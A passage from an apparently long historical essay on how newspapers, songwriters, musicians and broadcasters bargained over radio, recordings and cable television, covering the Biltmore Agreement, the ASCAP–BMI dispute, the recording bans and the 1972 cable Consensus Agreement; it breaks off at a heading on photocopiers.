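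The newspapers' favourite example of inaccurate radio news was the coverage of the kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son in March 1932. Local and network stations broadcast hundreds of bulletins in the first week. Marlen Pew, editor of the newspaper trade paper Editor and Publisher, said that radio had falsely reported three times that the child had been found. Jackaway looked for evidence and found little. Hundreds of people telephoned a Philadelphia newspaper about one such report, but nobody could identify the station. The Federal Radio Commission, which regulated broadcasting, suspected an amateur or unlicensed station. People also repeated a false story that the child's nurse had killed herself, but investigators could not find anyone who had heard it on the air.

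Newspapers made similar mistakes. Pew himself told a meeting of editors that reporters had faked a good deal of the news printed about the kidnapping. A student at Columbia University's journalism school found that one New York daily had attacked radio for spreading rumours on the same day it ran a baseless Lindbergh story. The charge that radio reporters had no training was also often wrong. Many of the reporters stations sent to cover the kidnapping had worked for newspapers, as had much of the staff at CBS and Transradio.

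None of this proves that radio was as accurate as the press, because nobody counted the errors in comparable samples of both. Live reporting also leaves less time to check facts. Newspapers accused stations of exaggerating the Chicago stockyards fire of May 1934 and of frightening people with rumours of tidal waves after a California earthquake in 1933, but such accusations come mostly from newspapers.

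The terms of the Biltmore Agreement are better evidence of what the publishers wanted. Using agency copy may have made some bulletins more reliable, but the other restrictions, such as the ban on sponsorship and on morning bulletins before 9:30, had nothing to do with accuracy. The agreement set no standards for checking facts or training reporters, and it closed CBS's news service, which employed experienced journalists. Editor and Publisher had also complained that radio could offer only headlines, yet the agreement limited the networks to five-minute bulletins, leaving voters who relied on radio with even less news.

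Newspapers again questioned radio's competence to handle news after 30 October 1938, when CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, partly in the form of news bulletins about a Martian invasion. Some listeners were frightened, and front pages across the country reported a mass panic. *Editor and Publisher* argued that radio had still not shown it could do the job.

The panic was probably much smaller than the headlines suggested. A ratings service telephoning homes that evening found only about 2% of those it reached listening to the play. Because the play was fiction, it showed that listeners trusted the form of a radio bulletin, not that radio journalists got their facts wrong. That trust was a hazard, and CBS promised not to use simulated bulletins that way again. By 1938 the campaign against radio news was effectively over, and many publishers owned stations.

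### Were they right about government control?

The publishers' warnings about government control were better founded. Radio stations, unlike newspapers, needed a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to operate. Carl Ackerman, dean of the Columbia School of Journalism, compared these licences to the printing licences that European monarchs had used to control the press. Others pointed to Hitler and Mussolini, who were using radio for propaganda.

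At home, publishers pointed to Roosevelt, whose radio talks reached the public directly. Most newspapers opposed his New Deal, and a White House spokesman said openly that the president relied on radio for that reason. In 1936 he won 46 of the 48 states. The ANPA's radio committee warned that such broadcasts might encourage dictatorship. The talks did not censor anyone, but they meant publishers could no longer choose which of the president's words reached the public.

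In April 1933, before the Biltmore meeting, the same committee had taken a very different position. It suggested that the United States look at the European model, and said that the way to control news broadcasting was government ownership, in cooperation with the newspapers, or strict government regulation. It dropped the subject once the networks had agreed to stop competing. Fear of the state was probably not its main concern in both years.

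Even so, licensing exposed stations to pressure. In the winter of 1936 to 1937, after most papers had opposed Roosevelt's re-election, Senator Burton Wheeler and other Democrats proposed to limit or ban newspaper ownership of stations. Critics called this revenge. Congress passed nothing, and a long FCC inquiry that began in 1941 ended without a general rule. But the clearest case of political pressure on radio news in these years came from the publishers, who used the networks' fear of Washington to get CBS to close its news service. Jackaway notes that the predicted government takeover never came.

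### Why the limits lasted longer in Britain

British newspapers got a similar restriction earlier and kept it for much longer. The British Broadcasting Company (BBC), set up by radio manufacturers in 1922 and made a public corporation in 1927, held the only broadcasting licence. It took its news from the established agencies and agreed to broadcast none before 7 p.m., which protected sales of evening papers. The limit moved to 6:30 p.m. in 1927 and later to 6 p.m., and ended only when war began in September 1939.

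During the General Strike of May 1926, most newspapers could not print normally, so the BBC broadcast several bulletins a day, starting in the morning. The rule limiting BBC news to the evening returned once the papers resumed normal printing, which showed that it was a commercial arrangement.

The most obvious reason the British compromise lasted is that Britain had no independent stations. A British Transradio would have had nobody to sell to, whereas Moore had about 450 possible customers in the United States. The BBC was also funded by a licence fee and carried no advertising, so an earlier bulletin would have earned it nothing, while American stations gave up income every day they observed the Biltmore rules. Because the BBC didn't compete with newspapers for advertisers, a compromise was easier for both sides to accept.

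The law also differed. The BBC's position depended on a state licence, while the American plan depended on good faith. Until after the Second World War, Britain had no general competition statute like the one that worried Hanson. Britain had all these conditions at once, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. But it suggests that a restriction on a new medium lasts when nobody outside the agreement can enter the market and those inside it cannot earn more by leaving.

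This stable arrangement limited British listeners' access to broadcast news. For almost 17 years, except in emergencies, they had to wait until evening to hear it, though the BBC's first bulletin came earlier than the 9 p.m. bulletin the Biltmore Agreement allowed.

The single licence also gave ministers a means of pressure like the one American publishers had warned about. During the General Strike, the BBC kept the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, off the air after the government objected. The newspapers' limits on bulletins did not prevent such interference because they covered only the timing of news broadcasts.

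## Songwriters, musicians and radio, 1914 to 1948

Songwriters had a stronger legal position against radio than newspapers, which could not use copyright to keep news off the air. American law gave the owner of a song control over its public performance for profit, and stations filled much of the day with music. In 1914 a group that included the composer Victor Herbert and the lawyer Nathan Burkan, both veterans of the fight over piano rolls, founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) to collect payment for performances. In 1917 the Supreme Court ruled for Herbert against a New York restaurant that had performed his music, even though its diners paid only for their food. After that ruling, radio stations had little hope of avoiding payment by arguing that they charged listeners nothing, because they made their money from advertising.

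### One licence for every song

Writers and publishers who joined ASCAP gave it the right to license performances of everything they had written and everything they would write as members. ASCAP sold each station a blanket licence, which let the station play any song in the catalogue as often as it liked for a single fee. It deducted its costs from the fees and divided the rest among its members. It sued stations that played its songs without a licence.

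This arrangement saved much negotiation. *Portrait of a "Protector"* (1940), a pamphlet by ASCAP's opponents at the National Association of Broadcasters, counted 141 publishing companies among ASCAP's members, and the trade magazine Broadcasting (1942) counted 888 commercial stations. Stations and publishers would have needed about 125,000 contracts to deal with each other directly, but needed only about 1,000 with ASCAP between them. The Justice Department's *Memorandum of the United States in Support of the Joint Motion* (2000) adds that a blanket licence lets a station change its programme at the last minute and play new songs at once, without worrying about accidental infringement.

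But owners who might have undercut one another now charged one price, and in 1941 ASCAP's songs accounted for roughly 98% of musical performances. The blanket fee also made it hard for a competitor to enter the market. Suppose a station earns $100,000 a year and pays ASCAP 5% of it, or $5,000. A new society offers enough good songs to fill half the station's music programmes for $1,000. If the station accepts, it pays $6,000, because its ASCAP fee stays the same however little ASCAP music it plays. If ASCAP charged only for the programmes that used its songs, the station would pay $2,500 to ASCAP and $1,000 to the new society, saving $1,500.

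### ASCAP's price and the broadcasters' answer

From 1932 ASCAP charged stations a percentage of their total income, including income from news and other programmes without music. By 1940 the rate was 5%. The broadcasters objected to this and to the way ASCAP treated songwriters. According to their pamphlet, a writer needed five successfully published songs to apply for membership, the directors elected one another, and 97% of the writers' share of the money went to about 280 people. These claims come from ASCAP's opponents, but the Justice Department also alleged that large publishers controlled the society and its payments.

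ASCAP also had a grievance, because national networks sold advertising and passed part of the income to their local stations, but only the stations paid ASCAP. The Harvard Crimson's *Sour Notes* (1940) reports that ASCAP thought the networks had arranged their accounts to reduce even those payments. In 1940 ASCAP offered new ten-year licences with lower rates for some small stations and a new fee of 7½% on network income. Reports from the time do not support the claim in some later histories that ASCAP tripled its rate. Broadcasters paid about $5.2 million in 1940 and estimated the new terms would cost them about $9 million a year.

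The broadcasters had already founded a rival society, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), in 1939 and sold its shares to stations. Their association's president, Neville Miller, travelled 25,000 miles to sign them up. By January 1940 he had contracts from 160 stations and, with the networks' pledges, about $900,000 in assured funds, according to Broadcasting (1950). BMI leased a catalogue of about 2,500 songs, mostly cowboy, folk and "hillbilly" music, from one publisher and bought 2,000 more from another. By June its staff were producing about seven new songs a week, and some 25 new arrangements of songs whose copyright had expired.

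BMI also paid songwriters one cent each time a station broadcast one of their songs, so 20 performances on a network of 50 stations earned $10. Writers whom ASCAP had not admitted could now collect money from radio without persuading a board of established songwriters to admit them.

### Ten months off the networks

On 1 January 1941 the networks stopped playing ASCAP's songs, including those of Irving Berlin, Cole Porter and Jerome Kern. They played BMI's tunes, Latin American ballads and old songs that were out of copyright instead. They played Stephen Foster's "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair" so often that The Harvard Crimson's *The Folklore of ASCAPitalism* joked that her hair had turned grey. Some independent stations still had ASCAP licences, and Time's *Radio* reported that about 110 of them were to carry a weekly ASCAP concert.

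ASCAP's bargaining power depended on advertisers leaving the networks when its famous songs went off the air. But Broadcasting (1950) gives an estimate of $107 million for network sales in 1941, 10% more than in 1940. Rearmament was lifting the whole economy that year, so the increase doesn't prove that listeners were content, but falling sales were not forcing the networks to settle.

Mutual, the smallest national network, settled first, in May. It agreed to pay 3% of its receipts for four years and 3½% after that. Time's *Radio* describes how its manager, Fred Weber, spent a Sunday in a hotel room telephoning station owners until 86 of 169 had voted for the deal. The agreement let Mutual play songs that NBC and CBS could not, which gave ASCAP some leverage over both.

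NBC and CBS held out for a lower price. They agreed in late summer to pay 2¾% on network programmes and 2¼% on local ones, according to Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music*. ASCAP's songs returned to both networks at the end of October. As part of the settlement, ASCAP dropped a planned lawsuit accusing the networks, the broadcasters' association and BMI of conspiring to keep its music off the air.

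One member of the association's executive committee, John Gillin of station WOW in Omaha, voted against the terms. Broadcasting's *Network ASCAP Contract Faces Battle* (1941) reported that he called a new blanket contract "tantamount to sabotaging BMI." By the earlier arithmetic, a station that had paid for all of ASCAP's songs would save nothing by playing BMI's, which is why he was worried.

BMI survived anyway. By May 1942, 728 of the 888 commercial stations had signed eight-year BMI licences, and 635 had ASCAP contracts. Carl Haverlin of BMI estimated from the contracts signed by then that stations would pay ASCAP $2.5 million and BMI $1.5 million that year. That total of $4 million was nearly a quarter less than they had paid ASCAP alone in 1940. The saving was smaller over the whole dispute, because stations had also spent about $1.8 million on BMI's shares and first licences.

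ASCAP gave its customers a reason to pay for a competitor when it withdrew its songs in a dispute over price. The news agencies had opened the market to Transradio in much the same way when they cut off radio. BMI was better protected than Transradio because its customers owned it. They had a reason to keep it alive even when ASCAP was cheap, since without BMI they would have no alternative when ASCAP made its next demand.

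### Did the boycott change American music?

Several histories credit the boycott with bringing rural white and Black music to a national audience. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Music Wars of the 1940s* (2022) describes how stations turned to the "hillbilly" and "race" records that ASCAP had not bothered with, genres the industry later renamed country and rhythm and blues. BMI's purchases support part of this account, since more than half of its first two catalogues consisted largely of hillbilly, cowboy and folk songs. BMI's payment rule also let writers of this music earn something from each broadcast.

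However, the boycott was probably not the main cause. Chicago's WLS had been broadcasting a country music show since 1924, and wartime migration and jukeboxes also spread these styles. The BMI hits that broadcasters boasted about in 1941, such as "I Hear a Rhapsody" and "My Sister and I," were ordinary popular ballads. The lasting change was that writers outside ASCAP now had somebody to collect their royalties, so they could make a living from their music when it became popular.

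Rivalry for airtime also involved bribery. At the broadcasters' 1942 convention, speakers complained of "payola," or bribes to performers and orchestra leaders to play particular songs, and put the total at half a million dollars. Publishers had been paying performers to promote songs long before BMI existed. Listeners could not tell whether a bandleader played a song because he liked it or because he had been paid.

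### The 1941 decree and the court that sets fees

The government intervened while ASCAP's songs were off the networks. In February 1941 the Justice Department brought criminal and civil cases against ASCAP under competition law. On 4 March a federal court in New York entered a consent decree, which is a court order agreed between the government and the defendant. BMI accepted a similar one. ASCAP's had four main terms for stations:

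- ASCAP could no longer take exclusive rights from its members, so a songwriter could also license a station directly.
- It had to offer the same prices and terms to similar customers.
- It had to offer radio stations a per-programme licence, which charged only for programmes that used its music.
- A network's licence had to cover the local stations that carried its programmes.

The decree did not set a price, and the boycott lasted almost eight more months. In 1950 the court added two provisions that made it much harder for ASCAP to refuse a license. ASCAP had to license any user who applied in writing, and if the two sides could not agree on a fee, the user could ask the court to set a reasonable one. The user could play the songs while the case went on.

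Unlike the two-cent royalty on piano rolls, a fee set by the court applies only when negotiation fails, and the court can adjust it as circumstances change. ASCAP cannot threaten to withdraw its catalogue, and the rule on equal terms lets a small station benefit from a rate that larger ones have fought for. Any station could therefore deal with ASCAP, even though it held most of the country's music.

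Stations have had more trouble with the per-programme licence. In 1942 only 102 of ASCAP's 635 commercial contracts were per-programme. ASCAP later asked for much higher rates for the licence and added burdensome reporting rules, and in 1994 a judge said it aimed to keep the licence "technically available but practically illusory." The Justice Department concluded that fee cases were costly and that not every user could realistically bring one. A revised decree in 2001 required per-programme and blanket licences to cost a typical user about the same.

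Cinemas had less need of a collective seller, so they got a different remedy. A film producer already had to negotiate with a song's owner for the right to put it on the soundtrack, and could buy the performance right at the same time. In 1948 a federal court found that collective licensing did not make these deals any easier, and barred ASCAP from licensing cinemas. Whether users could easily deal with the owners themselves is also a useful test for collective licences for AI.

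In 2000 ASCAP and BMI each accounted for between 45% and 55% of the music performed in most venues, and a third society, SESAC, for less than 5%. If the shares were 48%, 48% and 4%, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, would be about 4,600, compared with about 9,600 when ASCAP had 98%. Most stations need both large catalogues, so ASCAP and BMI have little reason to undercut each other, and the fall in the HHI overstates how much stations benefited.

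Songwriters have their own objections to the decrees. Delrahim (2021), in *Statement of the Department of Justice*, warned that songwriters might earn less under the decrees than in a free market, and noted that newer societies operate without the same constraints. But many licensees said that the decrees were largely working, and the department closed its review without ending them. Stations still have to pay for the licence. Coats (2026), in *Four Radio Groups Face ASCAP Suits Over Unlicensed Music*, reported that in June 2026 ASCAP sued four radio groups with 15 stations, alleging that they had played its members' music for several years without paying.

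### The musicians' recording ban

The musicians who played on records had no such right to sell. Recordings still had no federal copyright, and in 1940 a federal appeals court let a station broadcast records it had bought over the objections of the bandleader, Paul Whiteman. Stations could play records instead of hiring live musicians, who received nothing for the broadcast. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, could still refuse to make more records.

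On 1 August 1942 the union's president, James Petrillo, stopped members from recording, though they could still perform live, including on radio. He wanted the record companies to pay a royalty on their sales into a fund for unemployed musicians.

The companies had several weeks' notice and used it to stockpile recordings, according to the University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*. They also reissued old records, including Frank Sinatra's "All or Nothing at All," which sold better the second time. Singers did not need the union's permission, so the companies recorded vocal groups that imitated instruments.

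How long a record company could wait depended on its back catalogue. Decca, the smallest of the three big companies, signed in September 1943. Capitol, founded in 1942, had almost nothing to reissue and signed a month later. Columbia and Victor held out until November 1944, even after the government's wartime labour board had ordered the musicians back to work. By then their smaller competitors had been selling new band recordings for a year. Mutual had also settled with ASCAP before the larger networks did. In both disputes the firm that could least afford to wait signed first, which made waiting more expensive for the others.

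Under the agreement, the companies paid the union a fraction of a cent on a cheap record and a few cents on an expensive one. The union spent the money hiring local members to play free public concerts, but this did not bring back many regular jobs. A royalty of one cent on each of the 127 million records Americans bought in 1941 would have raised $1.27 million, which would have employed fewer than 500 musicians full time at $50 a week. The radio stations and jukebox owners who were replacing live players with records paid nothing into the fund and did not promise to hire anyone.

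Some members may even have lost work because of the ban. It let singers keep releasing new records for two years while bandleaders released few, and by the end of the decade the singers were the stars and most of the big bands had gone. The war also took players from the bands and made travel difficult, so the ban probably hastened a decline already under way. The ban left few recordings from the first years of bebop, the small-group jazz that emerged at the time, so some of that music is permanently lost. It did help smaller record companies compete with Columbia and Victor, though Capitol's later growth had other causes too.

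In 1947 Congress made it illegal for employers to pay into a fund that a union alone controlled. Petrillo called a second recording ban on 1 January 1948. It ended that December when the companies agreed to pay the royalties to an independent trustee, whose fund still operates.

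## Cable television and the negotiated rules of 1972

Cable television at first helped broadcasters by bringing them viewers they could not otherwise reach, though cable companies paid them nothing. From the late 1940s, small firms in mountain valleys and remote towns with poor television reception put up tall antennas and ran wires to people's homes for a monthly fee. In 1959 the FCC declined to regulate the business. In 1960 it had 650,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of American homes, according to Hazlett's *CATV* (1991).

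Cable became a rival to local television stations in the 1960s, when cable companies began using microwave relays to bring in stations from distant cities. Where viewers already had three clear channels, these extra stations were the main reason to pay for cable. They also took viewers from the local stations, which priced advertising by audience size.

Imported stations threatened the owners of films and programmes too. Suppose a local station would pay $10,000 for the exclusive right to show a film in its city. If it expects a cable company to bring in the same film from a distant station, it may offer only $8,000. The owner loses $2,000 and gets nothing from the cable company. The distant station is unlikely to make up the difference, because most of its advertisers are local businesses with no use for viewers 200 miles away.

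The public argument was mostly about local service. The FCC wanted each community to have its own stations, but many of the newer ones broadcast on UHF frequencies and had a worse picture and small audiences. The FCC feared that imported channels would ruin these stations. Like the newspapers that had warned about radio, the broadcasters could appeal to an ideal that matched their commercial interest. But cable also helped UHF stations in one way, because it made their picture as good as any other station's.

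### The freeze

From 1966, a cable company could import a distant station into any of the 100 largest television markets only if it showed at a hearing that this was consistent with the "healthy maintenance" of local television. Those markets held about 86% of homes with television, according to *Malrite of New York v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), a Second Circuit appeals court ruling on the later repeal of the cable limits.

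The hearings proved slow and complicated. In December 1968 the FCC suspended them and proposed letting cable companies import any programme with the distant station's consent. The FCC's *Federal Communications Commission Reports* (1972) describe a trial of this idea in Owensboro, Kentucky. Two networks and some stations and programme owners refused. Some said that another firm already held exclusive rights in Owensboro, and others that they did not control the music in their own programmes. When the company asked for one station's local news, the station referred it to NBC, which had supplied some of the film, and NBC refused. A few owners consented, either for a fee or for free.

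Television had no equivalent of ASCAP that could sell one licence for all programmes. Almost every request for consent across the country failed, and the period became known as the freeze.

Programme owners had meanwhile sued under copyright law. In *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that a cable company did not "perform" the programmes it picked up from nearby stations, and so owed no fee. The Court thought a cable system was more like a viewer with a good antenna than like a broadcaster. It was applying the 1909 act and, as in the piano-roll case, left any change to Congress. The ruling did not settle whether cable companies owed fees for distant stations. CBS sued the cable company Teleprompter over that question, and in 1974 the Supreme Court again ruled for cable.

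In 1971, however, the Teleprompter case was undecided and copyright legislation was stalled in Congress. Broadcasters and programme owners threatened to block any rules letting cable companies import stations unless those companies paid for copyright. Cable companies would not support copyright legislation until they had the rules. The Senate's copyright subcommittee would not act until somebody settled the cable question.

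### The Consensus Agreement

On 5 August 1971 the FCC sent Congress a plan to let cable companies import a limited number of stations into the big markets. That November Clay Whitehead, head of the White House's Office of Telecommunications Policy, made a last attempt to get the industries to agree, with the support of the FCC's chairman, Dean Burch. Television Digest (1971) reported that Whitehead planned to see each side separately, because putting them in one room "would be hopeless," and to offer them all the same take-it-or-leave-it terms. Officials expected the cable association to accept because it might otherwise lose everything in Congress.

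Burch later explained why all three industries had reason to settle. Broadcasters feared that the August plan would take effect and that CBS would then lose to Teleprompter, while cable companies feared that CBS would win. Programme owners wanted to protect their sales in the biggest cities. In Shavell's terms, both sides were pessimistic about the same case, which leaves a wide range of settlements that both would accept.

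The text of the agreement is an appendix to the FCC's *Cable Television Report and Order* (1972). Its main terms were these:

- **Imported stations.** The agreement kept the limits in the FCC's August plan. In the 50 largest markets a cable company could offer three network stations and three independents, counting local ones. In the next 50 it could offer three and two, and in smaller markets three and one. If local stations already filled the quota in a top-100 market, it could still import two more.
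- **Exclusivity.** In the 50 largest markets, cable companies had to black out an imported programme for a year after its owner first sold it to a station anywhere in the country. They also had to black it out for as long as a local station held an exclusive contract for it. In the next 50 markets this protection lasted no more than one or two years, depending on the type of programme. Smaller markets had none.
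- **Neighbouring cities.** An independent station from a nearby city counted as local, and so fell outside the quota, only if it had at least 2% of local viewing hours and 5% of homes watched it each week. The FCC had proposed 1% of viewing hours.
- **Choice of station.** A company that imported a station from one of the 25 largest markets had to choose from the two nearest of them. When it had to black out a programme from such a station, it could fill the gap with a programme from any station in the country.
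- **Existing systems.** Cable systems already in operation could keep the stations they carried.
- **Copyright.** Everybody would support a law giving cable companies a compulsory licence for local stations and for the imported stations allowed under these limits. If the industries could not agree on fees, an arbitrator would set them. Any further stations that the FCC allowed later would fall outside the licence.

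In February 1972 the FCC adopted rules based on the agreement, and they took effect on 31 March. The rules also required new cable systems in the big markets to provide channels for the public, schools and local government, a requirement the agreement had not mentioned.

The Consensus Agreement became federal regulation, unlike the Biltmore Agreement on radio news. It therefore also bound cable companies outside the national association, which reportedly represented less than half of the country's systems. The main limits on cable lasted until 1981, far longer than the Biltmore limits on radio news.

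### The quarrel inside the FCC

Commissioner Nicholas Johnson wrote that future students would look to the cable case for "the decision making process at its worst." The industries had negotiated in private with the White House and the FCC's chairman, Dean Burch. No one representing the public or small-town stations was there. The other commissioners then had to accept or reject the result as a whole. Burch replied that they had debated every detail for weeks, and that Johnson had simply lost the vote.

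Johnson blamed the deal on the largest broadcasters, programme owners and cable companies, along with the White House, and called the broadcasters' political influence "unrivaled in our time." Burch also dismissed the charge that broadcasters had dictated the agreement. He said programme owners liked it most, cable companies came second and broadcasters were "a very distant third," and he pointed out that Frank Stanton of CBS had written to condemn it.

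The two men were comparing the agreement with different things. Broadcasters had lost ground since the freeze, because cable could now import stations into big cities, but they had gained exclusivity and a stricter test for neighbouring stations compared with the August plan, which Johnson had supported. The new exclusivity rules were most valuable to programme owners, who, according to Johnson, earned more than 80% of their income in the 50 largest markets. This supports both Burch's ranking and Johnson's complaint that the private talks had rewritten the public plan in favour of the industries.

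It is less clear whether the August plan could have survived without the deal. Burch said he had told the negotiators he would go ahead with it if they failed to agree. Commissioner Richard Wiley, who voted for the rules, thought the realistic choice was between this package and nothing. Burch wrote to Senator John McClellan, who chaired the copyright subcommittee, that without the agreement the FCC would probably not have chosen these exact changes. McClellan replied that adopting the agreement would make copyright legislation much easier to pass.

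Johnson and Burch also disagreed about how much cable the rules would allow. Johnson predicted that at least 40% of Americans, those in the largest cities, would not get cable. He calculated that a cable company in Charlotte, North Carolina, that imported an Atlanta station would have to black out more than 16 hours of the station's programmes a day. Burch thought the rules opened more than two-thirds of the 100 largest markets to cable, since 11 of the top 50 had no independent station and another 17 had only one.

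The rules affected cities unevenly. By the FCC's figures, excluding educational and foreign-language stations, cable could raise the number of stations available in Memphis from three to six, but could add only two in Los Angeles, which already had 11. On 4 February the New York Times reported that the rules limited cable's growth in cities, while the Washington Post reported that they opened the cities to it.

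Commissioner Robert E. Lee dissented for the opposite reason to Johnson, because he thought the rules would damage free television. He cited a 1970 study by RAND Corporation economist Rolla Edward Park, which suggested that the share of stations losing money could rise from 23% to 57%. But Park had assumed four imported stations in each market, while the new rules generally allowed two.

The negotiations did not cover accuracy, since cable companies mostly passed on other people's programmes unchanged. Lee, however, saw a risk to local news. He warned that a Richmond cable company importing a Washington station could replace the station's ten o'clock news with entertainment from New York or Los Angeles. The FCC's rules allowed this, and Lee thought the rules went beyond what the industries had agreed.

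### How much the limits held cable back

Subscriber numbers, which come from Hazlett, grew at every stage, but much the fastest growth came after 1980:

| Year | Subscribers (million) | Share of homes | Yearly revenue per subscriber | Rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.65 | 1.4% | not available | No FCC regulation |
| 1965 | 1.2 | 2.3% | not available | Just before the 1966 rules |
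| 1970 | 3.9 | 6.6% | $68 | Freeze in the 100 largest markets |
| 1975 | 8.0 | 12.4% | $82 | 1972 rules |
| 1980 | 15.2 | 19.8% | $139 | FCC votes to repeal the main limits |
| 1985 | 38.0 | 44.6% | $233 | Main limits gone; new cable law passed in 1984 |
| 1988 | 45.0 | 51.1% | $308 | Most price regulation gone |

The cable industry added about 0.5 million subscribers a year in the late 1960s, 0.8 million in the early 1970s, 1.4 million in the late 1970s and 4.6 million in the early 1980s. Johnson's forecast for the cities looked fairly accurate for most of the 1970s. In 1979 only about a third of homes with television could get cable, and most of those were outside the major cities.

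The bargain was probably a smaller cause of this than the timing suggests. The limit on imported stations was already in the August plan, and the agreement left it unchanged. The limit also seems to have had only a modest effect on demand. Studies that the FCC reviewed found that importing four independent stations raised subscription rates where cable was available by an average of at least nine percentage points. If each station contributed equally, going from two to four would have added four or five points.

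The agreement added exclusivity, and the FCC later found that stations rarely used it to demand a blackout. Exclusivity may still have done harm that this finding would miss, by discouraging companies from building cable systems in cities such as Charlotte. But Park had already predicted in 1971, before the exclusivity terms existed, that cable would struggle to make money in most of the large markets under the August plan.

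Another set of FCC rules, from 1969, restricted the films and sports that cable could sell as extra pay channels. An appeals court struck down the main restrictions in 1977. Pay subscriptions grew from 305,000 in 1975 to 7.4 million in 1980 and 35.4 million in 1985, helped by satellites that could deliver a channel to every cable system in the country. Pay channels gave city viewers with good reception a reason to buy cable. The restrictions on them were not part of the Consensus Agreement, so the agreement did not cause the whole delay.

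### Did cable harm local stations?

In 1971 a study for 20 television stations predicted that imported channels would cost stations at least 20% to 30% of their audience and drive many off the air. After several years of checking such predictions, the FCC concluded in 1979 that cable without limits on distant stations would take less than 10% of local stations' audiences and have only a slight effect on their income.

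The agreement had accidentally provided a way to test this. Because existing systems kept the stations they already carried, cable in some towns had never faced the new limits. If imported stations were ruinous, the independent stations in those towns should have suffered, but the FCC found they had prospered. It also examined the stations that complained of injury and found cable had not harmed them. Park reworked his data for the FCC to answer the industry's criticisms, and his results did not change.

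The test was imperfect because cable had not arrived early in these towns by chance. Places with poor reception, for example, would have attracted cable first and had weaker local stations to begin with. The Second Circuit decided only that the FCC's conclusion was reasonable, and noted that economists disagreed about the supply of new programmes. Stanley Besen had analysed the 1972 settlement in *The Economics of the Cable Television "Consensus"* (1974). In 1978 he and two colleagues argued that supply would fall if producers could not collect the full value of their work. Other economists thought supply would hold up because producers earned more than they needed to keep working.

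In 1980 the FCC voted to repeal the limits on imported stations and the exclusivity rules, with three commissioners dissenting in whole or in part. Broadcasters, programme owners and sports leagues challenged the decision, and the court kept the rules in force until it ruled for the FCC in June 1981.

### The licence outlasted the limits

Congress passed the copyright legislation in 1976, almost five years after the industries had promised to support it. By then the cable companies had won the Teleprompter case and owed nothing for any station. They accepted a compulsory licence anyway, since another Congress might have given programme owners the right to refuse. The licence let a cable company carry any station the FCC allowed without permission from the owners. Unlike the two-cent royalty of 1909, the fee depended on the company's income, as well as on the number of distant stations it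 carried.

In the Consensus Agreement, the compulsory licence covered only the stations allowed in 1972, so cable companies would have had to negotiate with copyright owners to add more. Under the 1976 act, the licence automatically covered any stations the FCC allowed, and a new body, the Copyright Royalty Tribunal, could raise the fees to compensate.

This left broadcasters in a weak position, because Congress had put cable's main gain into a statute, while the protection for broadcasters was only in the FCC's rules, which the FCC could repeal. The FCC began reviewing those rules within months, partly because they had been meant to make up for the missing copyright fees. The broadcasters argued in court that Congress had created the licence assuming the limits would stay. The court disagreed, pointing out that the act provided for higher fees if the FCC removed the limits.

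In *Reply Comments of the Bureaus of Competition, Economics and Consumer Protection* (1986), FTC staff concluded that the licence's costs to consumers probably far outweighed its benefits, and urged the FCC to seek its repeal. Congress had feared that cable companies could not afford to negotiate with every programme owner. The Owensboro trial gave some support to that fear, though some owners there had refused partly because the law was uncertain.

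### Why cable became a monopoly

By the end of the 1980s most American homes subscribed to cable, typically for 30 to 60 channels, according to Hazlett (1990). Hardly any could choose between cable companies, because the country had about 9,900 cable systems but only about 50 places where two competed directly. Investors were paying roughly $1,300 for each home that a system could reach, nearly four times the cost per home of building the system. The gap is a sign that they expected profits well above the competitive level.

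Local government was a more direct cause of cable monopolies than the 1972 bargain. A cable company needed a city's permission, called a franchise, to run wires through its streets, and many cities gave only one. Franchises were valuable enough to invite corruption, and in October 1971 a jury convicted Teleprompter's chairman, Irving Kahn, of bribery over the one in Johnstown, Pennsylvania. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, concluded in 1988 that exclusive franchises had seriously impeded competition and caused many of the industry's problems with market power. The FCC had noticed the pattern in 1968, four years before the bargain, when it wrote that cable tended to develop on a "noncompetitive, monopolistic basis in the areas served."

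Cable is also expensive to build, and a second network has to split customers with the first, so many towns might have had only one company even with open franchises.

In 1984 Congress removed two restraints on these local monopolies by ending state and local control of cable prices and barring telephone companies, the most likely competitors, from offering cable in their own areas (Crandall and Furchtgott-Roth 1996, *Cable TV*). Five years later the government's auditors found that basic cable prices had risen more than four times as fast as consumer prices since the controls ended. The NTIA noted that some of the increase may have made up for earlier controls that had kept prices artificially low. Subscribers were also getting more channels. The increases followed the 1984 law, more than a decade after the Consensus Agreement.

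The agreement may still have helped existing cable companies a little. A new competitor had to obey the 1972 limits, whereas a company already operating could keep the stations it already carried and offer them throughout its franchise area. That advantage ended with the limits in 1981, before the large price increases. Hazlett believes the FCC's protection of broadcasters had a longer effect, because the FCC issued so few television licences that viewers had little choice without cable. The FTC staff cited a study finding that basic cable was significantly cheaper where people could receive three or more local stations over the air.

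The compulsory licence probably strengthened cable's position more than either of these. It favoured cable over satellite television, though not one cable company over another, since any of them could use it. Satellite companies had no comparable right to carry local stations until Congress gave them one in 1999. Customers who switched from cable to a satellite dish could therefore lose their local channels or need an antenna to receive them.

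*Cable Regulation in the Satellite Era* (Crawford 2006) credits the 1999 law with spurring satellite's growth from 3% to 25% of cable and satellite customers over about a decade. Crawford found the evidence on price controls, which Congress had brought back in 1992, much less encouraging. If two satellite firms equally shared a quarter of the customers in a town that one cable company had served alone, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, would fall from 10,000 to about 5,900, which is still very high.

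## Photocopiers, video recorders and digital tape, 1973 to 1999

Roll makers, radio stations and cable companies used other people's works in their own businesses, so copyright owners knew whom to sue or make deals with. The makers of photocopiers and tape recorders only sold machines, and their customers did the copying in libraries, offices and living rooms. Journal publishers sued the institutions that copied, and film studios sued a manufacturer of video recorders. The music industry and the manufacturers of digital audio tape recorders agreed on a levy and asked Congress to enact it.

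### The library that copied 930,000 pages

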